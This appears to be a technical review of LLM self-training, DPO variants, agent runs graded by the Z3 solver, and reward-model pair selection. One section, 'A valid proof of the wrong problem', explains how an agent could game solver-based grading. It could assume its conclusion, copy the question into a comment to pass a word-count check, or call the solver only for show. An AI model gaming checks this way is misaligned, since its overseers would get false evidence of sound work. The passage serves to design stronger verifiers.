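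The gain from DPO is less certain. The usual scoring rule accepts the last product that the model marks as its answer, even if the model never ended its reasoning section. Under a stricter rule that counts only what comes after the reasoning, the gain falls from 3.9 points to 0.4, which is well within chance. The model failed to end its reasoning section in 18.5 per cent of responses after DPO, compared with 10.5 per cent before.

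Results for single types of reaction need even more care. The test set contains only 55 oxidations. Accuracy on them rose by 16.3 points with SFT, or nine more correct answers, and then fell by 20.0 points with DPO, or eleven fewer. When Aneesh and colleagues sampled the DPO model again for another experiment, with a single answer per reaction, its accuracy on oxidations was 50.9 per cent, compared with 21.8 per cent in the main run.

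That difference is too large to be ordinary sampling noise. One possible cause is the random seed, the number that determines a sampler's random choices. In the main run, every request to the teacher-trained model and the DPO model used the same seed, which could make similar prompts fail together. Requests to the model between them, which did well, had no fixed seed. The oxidation result is therefore weak evidence that DPO damaged anything.

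Better evidence of harm comes from a test in which the developers told the model that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, this lowered accuracy by 3.7 points for the teacher-trained model, 4.1 points after SFT on its own traces, and 9.2 points after DPO.

The model abandoned 31.0 per cent of its correct answers after the teacher stage, 21.5 per cent after SFT and 32.3 per cent after DPO, so DPO reversed the improvement from SFT. At every stage it corrected only about 6 per cent of its wrong answers. As a share of its accuracy after the neutral review, the loss was 13 per cent after the teacher stage, 11 per cent after SFT and 22 per cent after DPO, so the larger loss after DPO isn't simply a result of the model having more correct answers to lose. The selection process did not discourage the model from giving in, because the checker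 scored only first answers. The traces also contained few examples of reconsidering. Only 11 per cent of the teacher's traces contain a phrase such as "wait" or "let me reconsider", and the trained models' traces are similar.

### The likelihood term in the DPO loss

The developers added a term to the DPO loss that favours keeping the chosen trace probable:

Resonance loss = DPO loss − (0.2 / T) log p(y⁺ | x)

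T is the number of tokens in the chosen trace y⁺, so the added term is the per-token SFT loss, weighted by 0.2. Like the SFT term in BoNBoN, it guards against the DPO loss falling while both responses become less likely.

Suppose a chosen trace of 400 tokens starts with a log-probability of −60, the rejected trace starts with −62, and β is 0.1, as in Resonance. The table compares two ways training could widen the gap by 30.

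| | Chosen | Rejected | DPO loss | Likelihood term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −60 | −62 | 0.693 | 0.030 | 0.723 |
| Both fall | −70 | −102 | 0.049 | 0.035 | 0.084 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | −50 | −82 | 0.049 | 0.025 | 0.074 |

The DPO loss is the same in both cases, although the chosen trace has become about 22,000 times less likely in one and 22,000 times more likely in the other. The likelihood term favours the better outcome, but only by 0.010, and with this weight and traces of this length it is a mild correction. At the start of training, its gradient with respect to the chosen trace's log-probability has magnitude 0.2/400, or 0.0005, compared with 0.05 for the DPO loss. The DPO gradient shrinks as the gap between the chosen and rejected traces' log-probabilities grows, and once the gap has widened by 30, the likelihood term's gradient is about a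 tenth as large as the DPO loss's.

The idea comes from *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). They sampled 30 solutions to each training problem in GSM8K, the school mathematics dataset of Cobbe and colleagues, and trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. One round of training raised accuracy from 55.6 per cent to 61.8 per cent with plain DPO, and to 73.1 per cent with the likelihood term added. SFT on the correct solutions alone reached 65.2 per cent and also made the incorrect solutions more likely. Three more rounds of sampling and training with the combined loss raised accuracy to 81.6 per cent, though the last round added only half a point.

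Pang and colleagues also found that the chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO, especially when the model had already had SFT on those solutions. Resonance starts DPO in much the same position, just after SFT on its own correct traces. But Pang and colleagues tried weights between 0.25 and 2 for the term and settled on 1, while Resonance uses a weight below 0.25. The Resonance developers didn't train a version without the term, so nobody knows how much it contributed there.

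A loss that favours the chosen response can still make it less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trace this to pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses have similar internal representations, so an update that makes the rejected response less likely does the same to the chosen one. In a test with one-word answers, they trained a small model to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that became more likely.

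Their measure of similarity adds up the model's hidden vectors, the lists of numbers by which it represents the text at each token, over each response. With H⁺ for the chosen total and H⁻ for the rejected one, the score is

H⁺ · H⁻ − H⁺ · H⁺

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen response's probability. In an experiment on refusing unsafe requests, removing high-scoring pairs worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

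This gives some reason to worry about Resonance's use of near misses as rejected responses. But two traces can lead to similar molecules through different text, so chemical similarity is only a rough guide to similarity inside the model. If training does lower the probability of the chosen response, accuracy is likely to suffer, because each reaction has one accepted product and many wrong ones. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about mathematics, where earlier work found that DPO tends to reduce accuracy.

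The way DPO uses KL divergence may be part of the problem. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, prove that the DPO loss also fits an objective that penalizes changes in probability only for responses in the dataset. If some response outside the dataset earns at least as much reward, the best solution to that objective reduces both responses in a pair to at most 37 per cent (1/e) of their original probability. Their alternative multiplies β by q/p, the ratio of a response's reference probability to its current one, so the constraint gets stronger as the response becomes less likely. It performed about as well as DPO on standard tests.

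### When the model already solves most prompts

The larger Resonance model started from Qwen3.8-27B. Training on the same teacher traces alone raised its accuracy from 26.3 to 79.0 per cent, well above the 57.4 per cent the teacher scores when it can't see the product. SFT on the model's own traces then brought it to 79.3 per cent and DPO to 79.6 per cent, but neither change is distinguishable from chance.

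After the teacher stage, the two models were in very different positions on the 40,000 training reactions.

| Correct traces out of eight | 8-billion model | 27-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19,296 reactions | 1,108 reactions |
| One to seven | 20,588 reactions | 12,695 reactions |
| All eight | 116 reactions | 26,197 reactions |

Only partly solved reactions can supply pairs for DPO, and SFT on fully solved ones mostly repeats what the model would have written anyway. A simple calculation shows where the most useful prompts lie. Suppose the model solves a reaction with probability p, and training on one correct trace would make it succeed every time. The expected gain from eight samples is then

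(1 − p) × (1 − (1 − p)⁸)

This is 0.15 when p is 0.02, peaks at 0.68 when p is about 0.24, and falls to 0.10 when p is 0.9. Real training is much less effective than this and also carries over between reactions, but a prompt still has to yield a success and leave room for improvement, and a higher p makes the first more likely while reducing the second.

Reactions that the larger model solved every time produced 76 per cent of its 274,658 correct traces. To rebalance the data, the developers kept all 65,082 correct traces from partly solved reactions but only 32,541 from fully solved ones. For the 1,108 reactions that the model never solved, they added the recorded product without reasoning. Partly solved reactions then made up 66 per cent of the data, though the model had still solved these in 5.1 of 8 attempts on average. Because the number of traces per reaction was not capped, a reaction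 solved seven times contributed seven times as many traces as one solved once.

After SFT on this set, the model got 181 test reactions right that it had previously got wrong, but failed on 164 that it had previously got right. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that self-training helps only while a model still fails on much of its training set, and that developers can measure this before starting it. Sampling and training for the two later stages took more than 100 GPU-hours on the larger model.

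Their explanation is plausible, but the larger model was also trained less. Its SFT on its own traces made one pass through the data, compared with three for the smaller model, and updated only a small set of added weights. Its DPO stage ran for 378 steps, compared with 3,000. Memorisation may also have contributed, because the teacher stage had already shown both models the product of every training reaction. The larger model was right more often on training reactions (85.8 per cent) than on test reactions, even though the developers sampled the training traces at a higher temperature. If it memorised some of those products, its answers on the training reactions did not reveal mistakes that it would make on new reactions.

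Liu, Qian and Chen (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*. They selected logic problems that a model got wrong with its single most likely answer but right in at least one of eight samples. They compared training on these with training on a random draw from all the problems for which they had a correct response, keeping the number of problems and training steps the same. On the LogiQA 2.0 benchmark, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 50.3 to 62.6 per cent with the selected problems, to 60.3 per cent with the random draw, and to only 55.8 per cent with problems it already answered correctly.

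Selection did better in all six combinations of model and benchmark, by 1.6 points on average, though only one difference was statistically significant by itself. It helped least on Qwen2.5-7B, where drawing eight samples solved only about an additional 2 per cent of the test problems. The choice of data changed that model's score by at most about 1.5 points, much as it did for the larger Resonance model.

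Training on problems the model cannot solve can make it worse. Liu, Qian and Chen used the same budget to train the Llama model on problems it had answered wrongly, about half of which no sample had solved. It scored 9.5 points lower on one benchmark and 6.9 lower on the other than when trained on the selected problems. Most of the loss came from questions it had previously answered correctly. The 1,108 product-only examples in Resonance carry a similar risk, but they were about 1 per cent of the data, which also included many solved reactions that help to preserve existing skills.

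### Sharpening and new abilities

Aneesh and colleagues describe self-training in Resonance as mostly sharpening, an idea from *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that a model can improve without outside feedback because it is often better at recognizing a good response than at producing one. The model can sample several responses, keep the one it rates highest, for example by its own probability, and train on that. It then gives that response more readily, but it has learned nothing that wasn't already in it.

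In their formal definition, a sharpened model puts nearly all its probability on its own top-rated response for nearly every prompt. The number of samples needed grows with the average of 1/p, where p is the probability that the original model writes that response. A top-rated response that appears once in fifty attempts contributes 50 to this average, and one that appears half the time contributes 2.

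The Resonance models had a checker with the recorded products, which this theory leaves out. Such a checker can promote a correct product that the model considers unlikely. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, measured how much such outside labels add on logic puzzles. One round of DPO raised a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model's score from 31.0 to 40.7 per cent when the model judged its own answers, and to 46.6 per cent when an exact checker judged them. However, a checker can promote a correct answer only if the model samples one. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum I* (2026) proves that rejection-sampling fine-tuning works when the starting model has a reasonable chance of writing a correct trace for nearly every prompt.

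If self-training only sharpens, the final model should be more reliable on reactions that the earlier one could sometimes solve, but solve few others. Pass@k, the share of reactions with at least one correct answer among k samples, can test this. The table compares the smaller Resonance model after the teacher stage and after DPO. The vote takes the most frequent product among the k samples.

| | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 7 | k = 9 |
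|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@k, after teacher traces | 28.7 | 47.5 | 55.8 | 60.3 | 63.8 |
| Pass@k, after DPO | 41.6 | 56.9 | 62.5 | 65.7 | 67.9 |
| Vote, after teacher traces | 28.7 | 35.4 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 46.1 |
| Vote, after DPO | 41.6 | 46.9 | 50.0 | 52.1 | 54.0 |

The advantage in pass@k shrinks from 12.9 points at one sample to 4.1 at nine, as the sharpening account predicts. Even the remaining 4.1 points don't necessarily reflect new abilities. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ for the chance of solving a prompt within k independent attempts. If self-training raises p from 5 to 10 per cent on a reaction, the chance of success within nine attempts rises from 37 to 61 per cent, even though the model could already solve that reaction before self-training.

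Nine samples are too few to settle the matter. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) looks for new abilities in problems that a model can't solve with a large sampling budget before training but can solve with the same budget afterwards. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that in online reinforcement learning, the trained model sometimes solves fewer problems than its base model at large k. The Resonance curves are converging at k = 9, but how they would behave at larger k is unknown.

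A majority vote over nine answers from the teacher-trained model scores 46.1 per cent, compared with 41.6 per cent for a single answer from the DPO model. The two further stages of training that produced the DPO model therefore raised the score less than voting did, although voting requires nine traces for every question and the training is done only once.

The vote's accuracy also rose, from 46.1 to 54.0 per cent. This is harder to explain by sharpening alone, because making a model's most common answer more frequent doesn't change which answer is most common. Some of the improvement may arise because nine votes identify the most common answer more reliably when it is more frequent. But the checker may also have helped correct products replace wrong ones as the model's most common answer.

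Evidence from online reinforcement learning also suggests that a checker can do more than sharpen a model's existing distribution. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) sharpened a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model without training it, by sampling from its own distribution raised to the fourth power. This raised accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 71.1 to 73.5 per cent, while reinforcement learning with an answer checker raised it to 84.4 per cent. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning nearly doubled accuracy, while this sharpening gave no consistent gain. However, the sharpened model left more problems unanswered within the token limit, so these results may understate the benefit of sharpening.

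Some of the sharpening in Resonance may not come from the checker. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) examines a loop that trained a model on its own answers twice in each round and used top-p sampling, which cuts off the least likely tokens. In each round, the model kept 79.5 per cent of its entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Switching off the cut-off raised this to 85.6 per cent, and training on each answer only once raised it to 94.4 per cent. The smaller Resonance model was trained on its own traces three times with the same cut-off of 0.95, so it would probably have become more certain of its answers even without selection.

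Training on material from outside the model can teach it to solve problems it has never solved before. In *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model did this on some science problems, with success rates of up to 67 per cent, after training on expert solutions adapted to resemble its own writing. In Resonance, the starting model made a large difference on reactions that build a new ring containing atoms other than carbon. At every stage, the smaller model solved at most 1.9 per cent of them in nine attempts. The larger model learned from the same teacher traces and solved 42.7 per cent before it had trained on any traces of its own.

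## Agent runs checked by a logic solver: Sequent-Prover

The Resonance checker tested only the final product, so correct answers reached through bad chemistry entered the training data. An agent that works through tools leaves a record of its steps, and developers can set conditions on that record as well as on the answer. *Sequent-Prover* (Ganguly, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with three Qwen models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models answer reasoning questions by writing logic programs and running them in Microsoft's Z3 solver.

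Z3 reads a list of statements in a formal language called SMT-LIB and checks whether they can all be true at once. It returns "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds that they can, "unsat" if it proves that they can't, and "unknown" if it can't decide. To prove that a conclusion follows from premises, a program states the premises and the negation of the conclusion. An invented example is "All parcels on the van are insured. Parcel P7 is on the van. Is P7 insured?"

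```
(declare-sort Parcel 0)
(declare-fun onVan (Parcel) Bool)
(declare-fun insured (Parcel) Bool)
(declare-const p7 Parcel)
(assert (forall ((x Parcel)) (=> (onVan x) (insured x))))
(assert (onVan p7))
(assert (not (insured p7)))
(check-sat)
```

Z3 returns "unsat" because P7 can't be on the van and uninsured while the first rule holds, so the answer is yes. If the last assertion had been that P7 is insured, Z3 would have returned "sat", which shows only that the answer is compatible with the premises.

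Real questions need longer programs, and the first attempt often contains an error. The agent reads Z3's reply, revises the program and reruns it, for up to ten turns, before giving a final answer.

### Grading the work as well as the answer

A teacher model, DeepSeek-v4 Flash, generated the training runs using the same tools, without access to the correct answers. Most of the questions came from three datasets: AR-LSAT (puzzles from law-school admission tests), FOLIO (logic problems in plain English) and ZebraLogic (grid puzzles). The teacher usually generated three runs per question, but eight for part of AR-LSAT. Ganguly and colleagues then sorted the runs into three grades.

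| Grade | Condition | Runs | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | correct answer, properly finished, solver work passes the checks | 10,785 | SFT examples; chosen in DPO pairs |
| Silver | correct answer, weak solver work | 464 | rejected in DPO pairs |
| Rejected | wrong answer, unfinished, malformed or no solver program | 2,995 | rejected in DPO pairs |

They discarded another 63 runs because of infrastructure errors. The solver work has to meet three conditions. Z3 must have returned a verdict. The program must not be trivial, which rules out empty programs, very short stubs and programs that assert only things like "true". The program must also be grounded, meaning that it contains at least a quarter of the question's content words. The parcel program contains four of the five content words in its question, missing only the plural "parcels".

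If a single run earns Gold with probability Z, the chance of at least one Gold run among n is 1 − (1 − Z)ⁿ, as with pass@k. At Z = 0.05, this is 14 per cent for three runs, 34 per cent for eight and 81 per cent for 32. In *Sequent-Prover*, 75 per cent of the teacher's runs were Gold, although the paper describes its method as collecting a sparse tail of successes. At Z = 0.75, three runs include at least one Gold run 98 per cent of the time. But 75 per cent is an average, and results differed widely between questions. In three attempts, the teacher never found the right answer to 27 per cent of the AR-LSAT questions, compared with 15 per cent for FOLIO and 0.1 per cent for ZebraLogic. More runs would help mostly with AR-LSAT and FOLIO.

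Preference pairs were scarcer because three runs gave both right and wrong answers on only 24 per cent of AR-LSAT questions, 12 per cent of FOLIO questions and 10 per cent of ZebraLogic questions.

### Correct runs as rejected examples

Silver runs add some pairs and a different kind of contrast. A Gold run and a wrong run differ in their answers and usually in much else, and DPO can lower its loss through any of those differences. A Gold run and a Silver run give the same answer, so they differ mostly in the solver work. Without such pairs, nothing in the DPO data would discourage a model from working out the answer in ordinary text and calling Z3 for show.

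*CoME* (2026), a recipe for mobile agents, uses the same idea. When all the sampled runs for an action are correct, it rejects one that reached the right result through invalid intermediate steps.

Some evidence suggests that rejecting correct responses does little harm, although it could teach a model to avoid correct answers. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO on every combination of correct and incorrect responses to the same 3,500 mathematics problems. On science and engineering questions, the model scored 57.3 per cent after training on correct-over-incorrect pairs and 56.7 per cent after correct-over-correct pairs. Even training on incorrect-over-correct pairs slightly improved its mathematics. However, the pairs were not built to contrast strong working with weak working, so the experiment provides little evidence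 about how much Silver runs help.

Ganguly and colleagues never trained a version without the Silver pairs either. DPO did improve the solver work more than the answers, which is the best sign that the pairs work as intended. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the share of runs with both a correct answer and acceptable solver work rose 5.0 points over SFT, while accuracy per run rose only 0.5 points. The larger models showed the same pattern.

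### Leaving the solver's replies out of the loss

In each run, the model writes the reasoning, the programs and the answer, and Z3 returns the replies. Sequent-Prover masks the replies, so the SFT sum includes only tokens that the model wrote, and DPO compares only the probabilities of those tokens. Each reply still serves as context for what the model writes next.

The usual reason for the mask, given in *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, is that training without it would teach the model to predict a tool's output as if it were the model's own choice. In DPO, the unmasked loss would also lower the probability of Z3's error messages in rejected runs, although an error message should be likely after a faulty program.

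The measured effects of masking are mixed, and the clearest come from online reinforcement learning. *ZeroSearch* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions with retrieved documents. The model averaged 36.1 per cent over seven benchmarks with the documents masked and 34.5 per cent without masking.

Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, found evidence for the opposite choice, leaving the terminal's output unmasked. They fine-tuned Qwen models on 50,000 command-line runs, with and without that output in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model solved about 4.5 per cent of test tasks per attempt either way. After identical reinforcement learning, the masked version reached 5.6 per cent and the unmasked one 7.2 per cent. At 8 billion parameters, the masked version stayed ahead on single attempts but solved fewer tasks within 16 attempts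 (23.6 against 27.0 per cent). Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on the output preserves the model's ability to predict what its commands will do, which helps it explore later. Sequent-Prover has no reinforcement-learning stage, so masking probably did it little harm.

### Results for the three sizes

Each model made four runs on each of 7,254 questions from 37 benchmarks. The figures are percentages.

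| Model | Stage | Single run correct | At least one of four | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | base | 85.6 | 97.0 | 64.1 |
| | SFT | 96.0 | 99.5 | 89.2 |
| | DPO | 97.0 | 99.8 | 91.7 |
| 9 billion | base | 94.8 | 99.4 | 85.8 |
| | SFT | 97.2 | 99.7 | 92.3 |
| | DPO | 97.7 | 99.8 | 93.4 |
| 27 billion | base | 99.1 | 99.8 | 97.7 |
| | SFT | 98.9 | 99.9 | 97.1 |
| | DPO | 99.5 | 100.0 | 98.6 |

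The smallest model gained most, and much more in reliability than in coverage, as the sharpening account of Resonance would predict. Part of the jump in the last column follows from higher accuracy alone, since four independent runs would all succeed 54 per cent of the time at 85.6 per cent accuracy and 89 per cent of the time at 97.0 per cent. The agent also became more efficient. The 4-billion-parameter model made 2.5 solver calls per run, down from 4.1, and the share of calls that ended in an error fell from 41 to 19 per cent.

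The 27-billion-parameter model had little to gain, because it already answered 7,088 questions correctly in all four runs and just 153 correctly in only some runs. After SFT, it answered about 80 of those 153 correctly in all four runs, but no longer did so for about 130 of the 7,088. Spatial puzzles, which the three main training datasets don't cover, account for roughly three-quarters of the net loss. Reliability on them fell from 91.2 to 85.8 per cent after SFT and rose to 92.3 per cent after DPO.

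The answer check may be lenient, since the 27-billion-parameter base model got all 800 free-form questions right in every run, on datasets that include trivia and multi-step reading questions. The same check graded the training runs, so any leniency would have affected both evaluation and training.

In a separate test on 180 questions, a majority vote over 16 runs of the 4-billion-parameter base model did about as well as a vote over four runs of the trained model, but the base model used 6.6 times as many tokens.

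### Which parts of the recipe mattered

Ganguly and colleagues also trained four variants of the 4-billion-parameter model and tested them on 1,000 questions from five harder benchmarks.

| Version | Single run correct | At least one of four | All four correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on full Gold runs | 58.5 | 71.5 | 40.9 |
| SFT on final answers only | 40.7 | 65.4 | 12.6 |
| SFT without the grounding and triviality checks | 58.3 | 71.2 | 40.3 |
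| SFT, then DPO | 60.3 | 71.8 | 43.9 |
| SFT, then more SFT with equal compute | 59.1 | 70.0 | 44.0 |
| SFT, then DPO with three separate grades | 58.6 | 69.9 | 41.9 |

These scores are far below those in the main results on the same benchmarks. The questions were probably harder or the check stricter, so these scores are comparable only with one another.

Training on answers alone was by far the most harmful change, cutting all-four reliability from 40.9 to 12.6 per cent. The gains therefore come from imitating the solver work, not from seeing more correct answers. But because this variant removed the solver work from the training text, it doesn't show what would happen if developers selected runs by their answers and then trained on the whole run.

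The third row comes closer to that test. Dropping the two structural checks lowered all-four reliability by only 0.6 points, or six questions. Adding every silver run would have enlarged the SFT dataset by only 4 per cent, so the experiment was unlikely to find a large effect. Stricter acceptance would matter more with a teacher that often faked its solver work.

The evidence here for choosing DPO over more SFT is also weak. The two tie on all-four reliability, and DPO leads by one or two points on the other measures. Ranking Silver between Gold and Rejected did slightly worse than putting both Silver and Rejected on the losing side.

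### A valid proof of the wrong problem

Z3 checks only the program it receives. An agent can't alter Z3 the way it might alter a test file in its working folder, but it writes all the premises that Z3 uses. Translation errors can reduce accuracy even when nobody trains on them. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty*, found that translating questions into SMT-LIB changed accuracy by between +34.8 per cent on the logic benchmark ProofWriter and −44.5 per cent on FOLIO.

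In one FOLIO problem about animals near a campus, the task is to decide whether Rockie is a turtle. The premises imply that Rockie is a rabbit or a squirrel, but they don't rule out a rabbit being a turtle, so the expected answer is "uncertain". The 4-billion-parameter base model added a rule that a rabbit can't be a turtle, and Z3 then correctly proved that Rockie is not a turtle. The program was executable, grounded and non-trivial, so only the answer check could reject this run. If the expected answer had been "false", the run would have been Gold.

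This can easily happen with the parcel question. If the agent adds "P7 is insured" as a premise, Z3 still returns "unsat" and the answer is still yes, so the program meets every condition for Gold even though it assumes what it was meant to prove. The agent could also assert only the two premises, get "sat" and answer yes. That verdict doesn't establish whether P7 is insured, but the stated conditions require only that a verdict exists, even "unknown", not that it supports the answer.

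The answer check catches more bad translations when a question has more possible answers. A program that produces an arbitrary answer will be right half the time on a yes-or-no question and one time in five on a five-option AR-LSAT question, but almost never on a ZebraLogic grid. Developers who want a correct answer to be strong evidence of a correct translation should therefore prefer questions with many possible answers.

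Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for such errors in 303 logic problems that GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translated into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. They found no systematic cheating when a model wrote the translation and the proof together, and the models often reported failure instead of forcing a proof. But some bad translations escaped detection. In one problem, the premise was that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion was that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it were the conclusion, which made the proof trivial and the answer correct, and a language model acting as judge missed the error.

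Neither model had trained on runs selected by a proof checker. Training on runs selected this way could make such shortcuts more common, since a run that assumes its conclusion can be rated Gold as easily as one that proves it.

Formal validity is even weaker evidence when there is no known answer to compare with. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that translates university-level mathematical statements into Lean. Lean accepted 87.2 per cent of its translations as well formed, but only 57.7 per cent also passed checks by two language-model judges. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap came from real translation errors.

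The grounding check, which counts words, can't detect any of this. Reversing "all parcels on the van are insured" to "all insured parcels are on the van" leaves the score unchanged. The check also counts words in comments, which Z3 ignores, so an agent could pass by copying the question into a comment. Such copying doesn't explain the improvement in Sequent-Prover, because grounding still rose after training when Ganguly and colleagues removed the comments. They also found that the trained models' programs vary less in structure from run to run. Such variation predicted translation errors in their earlier work, but a model that makes the same mistake every time would also show little variation.

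*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) proposes a stronger check. A model translates the formal version back into English and then into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. Among rules from two Texas legal codes, those that failed the test showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much drift in meaning as those that passed. The check would catch many careless translations, but it would miss an invented premise that is kept in the English translation, because the premise would then appear in both formal versions.

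## Which response to reject when many are sampled

Pass-or-fail checkers don't rank failures, so Resonance and Sequent-Prover needed further rules to pick the rejected response in each pair. A reward model ranks every response, and developers who use one usually reject the lowest-scoring response. The lowest-scoring of five responses tends to be an ordinary weak answer, but the lowest-scoring of several hundred is an outlier. A model trained on pairs with such outliers can end up worse than one trained on pairs from batches of five.

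### The five-sample convention

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, sampled five responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.8, scored them with a reward model and used max-min pairing. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of instructions. Their main aim was to test a new loss, which drops DPO's reference model and compares average log-probabilities per token:

SimPO loss = − log σ( (β/T⁺) log p(y⁺|x) − (β/T⁻) log p(y⁻|x) − γ )

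T⁺ and T⁻ are the numbers of tokens in the chosen and rejected responses, and γ is the lead the chosen response should have over the rejected one. Without the division by length, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model wrote long, repetitive text and its score fell from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent.

That score is a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 questions. GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer to each question with GPT-4 Turbo's own answer, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Because the judge tends to favour long answers, the length-controlled win rate estimates what the result would be if both answers were equally long. This correction can reverse a ranking. In one comparison by Meng and colleagues, a model trained with a loss called CPO wrote answers 80 per cent longer than a DPO model's and had a higher raw win rate (28.8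 against 24.9 per cent), but the DPO model had a higher length-controlled win rate (26.8 against 23.8 per cent).

Later projects have mostly kept n small. *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization* (2025) adopts the five-sample recipe, the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) uses four samples, and *BEACON* (2025) uses 16 for its max-min baseline.

### Max-min pairing as n grows

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) kept the UltraFeedback prompts and the temperature of 0.8 but raised n from 5 to 200. They scored the responses with the reward model ArmoRM and trained four models with DPO: the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the base versions of both after a round of SFT.

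More samples did not reliably improve any of the four models. The Llama base model's score fluctuated, the Mistral base model's declined, and the instruction-tuned Mistral's rose slightly before falling. For the instruction-tuned Llama, Xiao and colleagues give exact figures and go up to 400 samples. The last column of the table below shows how many standard deviations the lowest score would lie from the prompt's mean if scores were normally distributed.

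| n | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Expected lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| no DPO | 23.8 | – |
| 2 | 31.9 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 45.2 | −1.2 |
| 20 | 46.9 | −1.9 |
| 60 | 43.0 | −2.3 |
| 200 | 43.1 | −2.7 |
| 400 | 42.0 | −3.0 |

Going from two samples to five raises the win rate by 13 points, and no further increase in samples adds more than two. Meng and colleagues put the standard deviation of a win rate in this range at about 1.4 points, so the rise between 5 and 20 samples could be chance. The fall of nearly five points between 20 and 400 samples is less likely to be chance.

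### Seven points on the reward distribution

To find out whether the chosen or the rejected response was at fault, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and selected seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the prompt's mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. Seven responses give 21 pairs in which the chosen response has the higher score. They built a dataset from each kind of pair and trained all four models on each dataset, for a total of 84 trained models.

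Choosing the response two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting the one two below gave the best result in most cases. The instruction-tuned Llama reached 48.18 per cent with these pairs, but only 34.63 per cent when the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, which left a narrow margin between it and the chosen response. DPO improved every model, even with the worst pairing.

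Xiao and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 400 samples per prompt. The figures are length-controlled win rates for the instruction-tuned Llama.

| Rejected response | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: 2 SD above mean |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| 2 SD below mean | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| 1 SD below mean | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| At the mean | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| 1 SD above mean | 42.3 | 35.2 |
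| 2 SD above mean | 28.4 | – |

The chosen responses are the same within each column, so the differences within a column come from the rejected response. Rejecting a response two standard deviations below the mean, instead of the lowest-scoring response, adds 7 points in one column and 11 in the other.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the rejected response should lie two standard deviations below the mean. But the table shows that when the chosen response is the highest-scoring one, rejecting any response between that point and the mean gives nearly the same result. The pairs at two standard deviations above and below the mean should be much alike whether they come from 200 samples or 400, yet one set gave 48.2 per cent and the other 50.7. That gap is a rough measure of the experiment's noise, so differences of a point or two between neighbouring rows mean little.

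They also tried rejecting the response closest to three or four standard deviations below the mean, and the results (44.1 and 43.6 per cent) were close to those from rejecting the lowest-scoring response (43.1 per cent). This adds little evidence about where the harm begins, because the response closest to either point is usually the lowest-scoring one. The lowest of 200 normal draws averages 2.7 standard deviations below the mean.

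### Why the lowest score makes a poor reject

Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting. They compared training losses on six datasets that used the highest-scoring response as chosen. The dataset that used the lowest-scoring response as rejected gave the lowest loss but not the best model. When the rejected response scored two standard deviations above the mean, the loss barely fell, probably because the two responses were too similar for the model to tell apart.

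Their theoretical argument is weaker. For large n, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores is roughly 2s√(2 log n), where s is the standard deviation of the scores. They put this gap into the log σ term of the DPO loss, which flattens as its input grows, and conclude that extreme pairs supply little learning signal. But the DPO loss doesn't contain the reward model's scores, and it flattens only after training has separated the two responses' probabilities. The argument must therefore also assume that DPO separates pairs with a wide reward gap more easily.

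The loss curves support that assumption, but they don't establish overfitting in the usual sense, where a model performs well on the training data and poorly on new data of the same kind. A model could also learn to tell the best response from the worst on any new prompt and still gain little, because it almost never writes anything like the worst.

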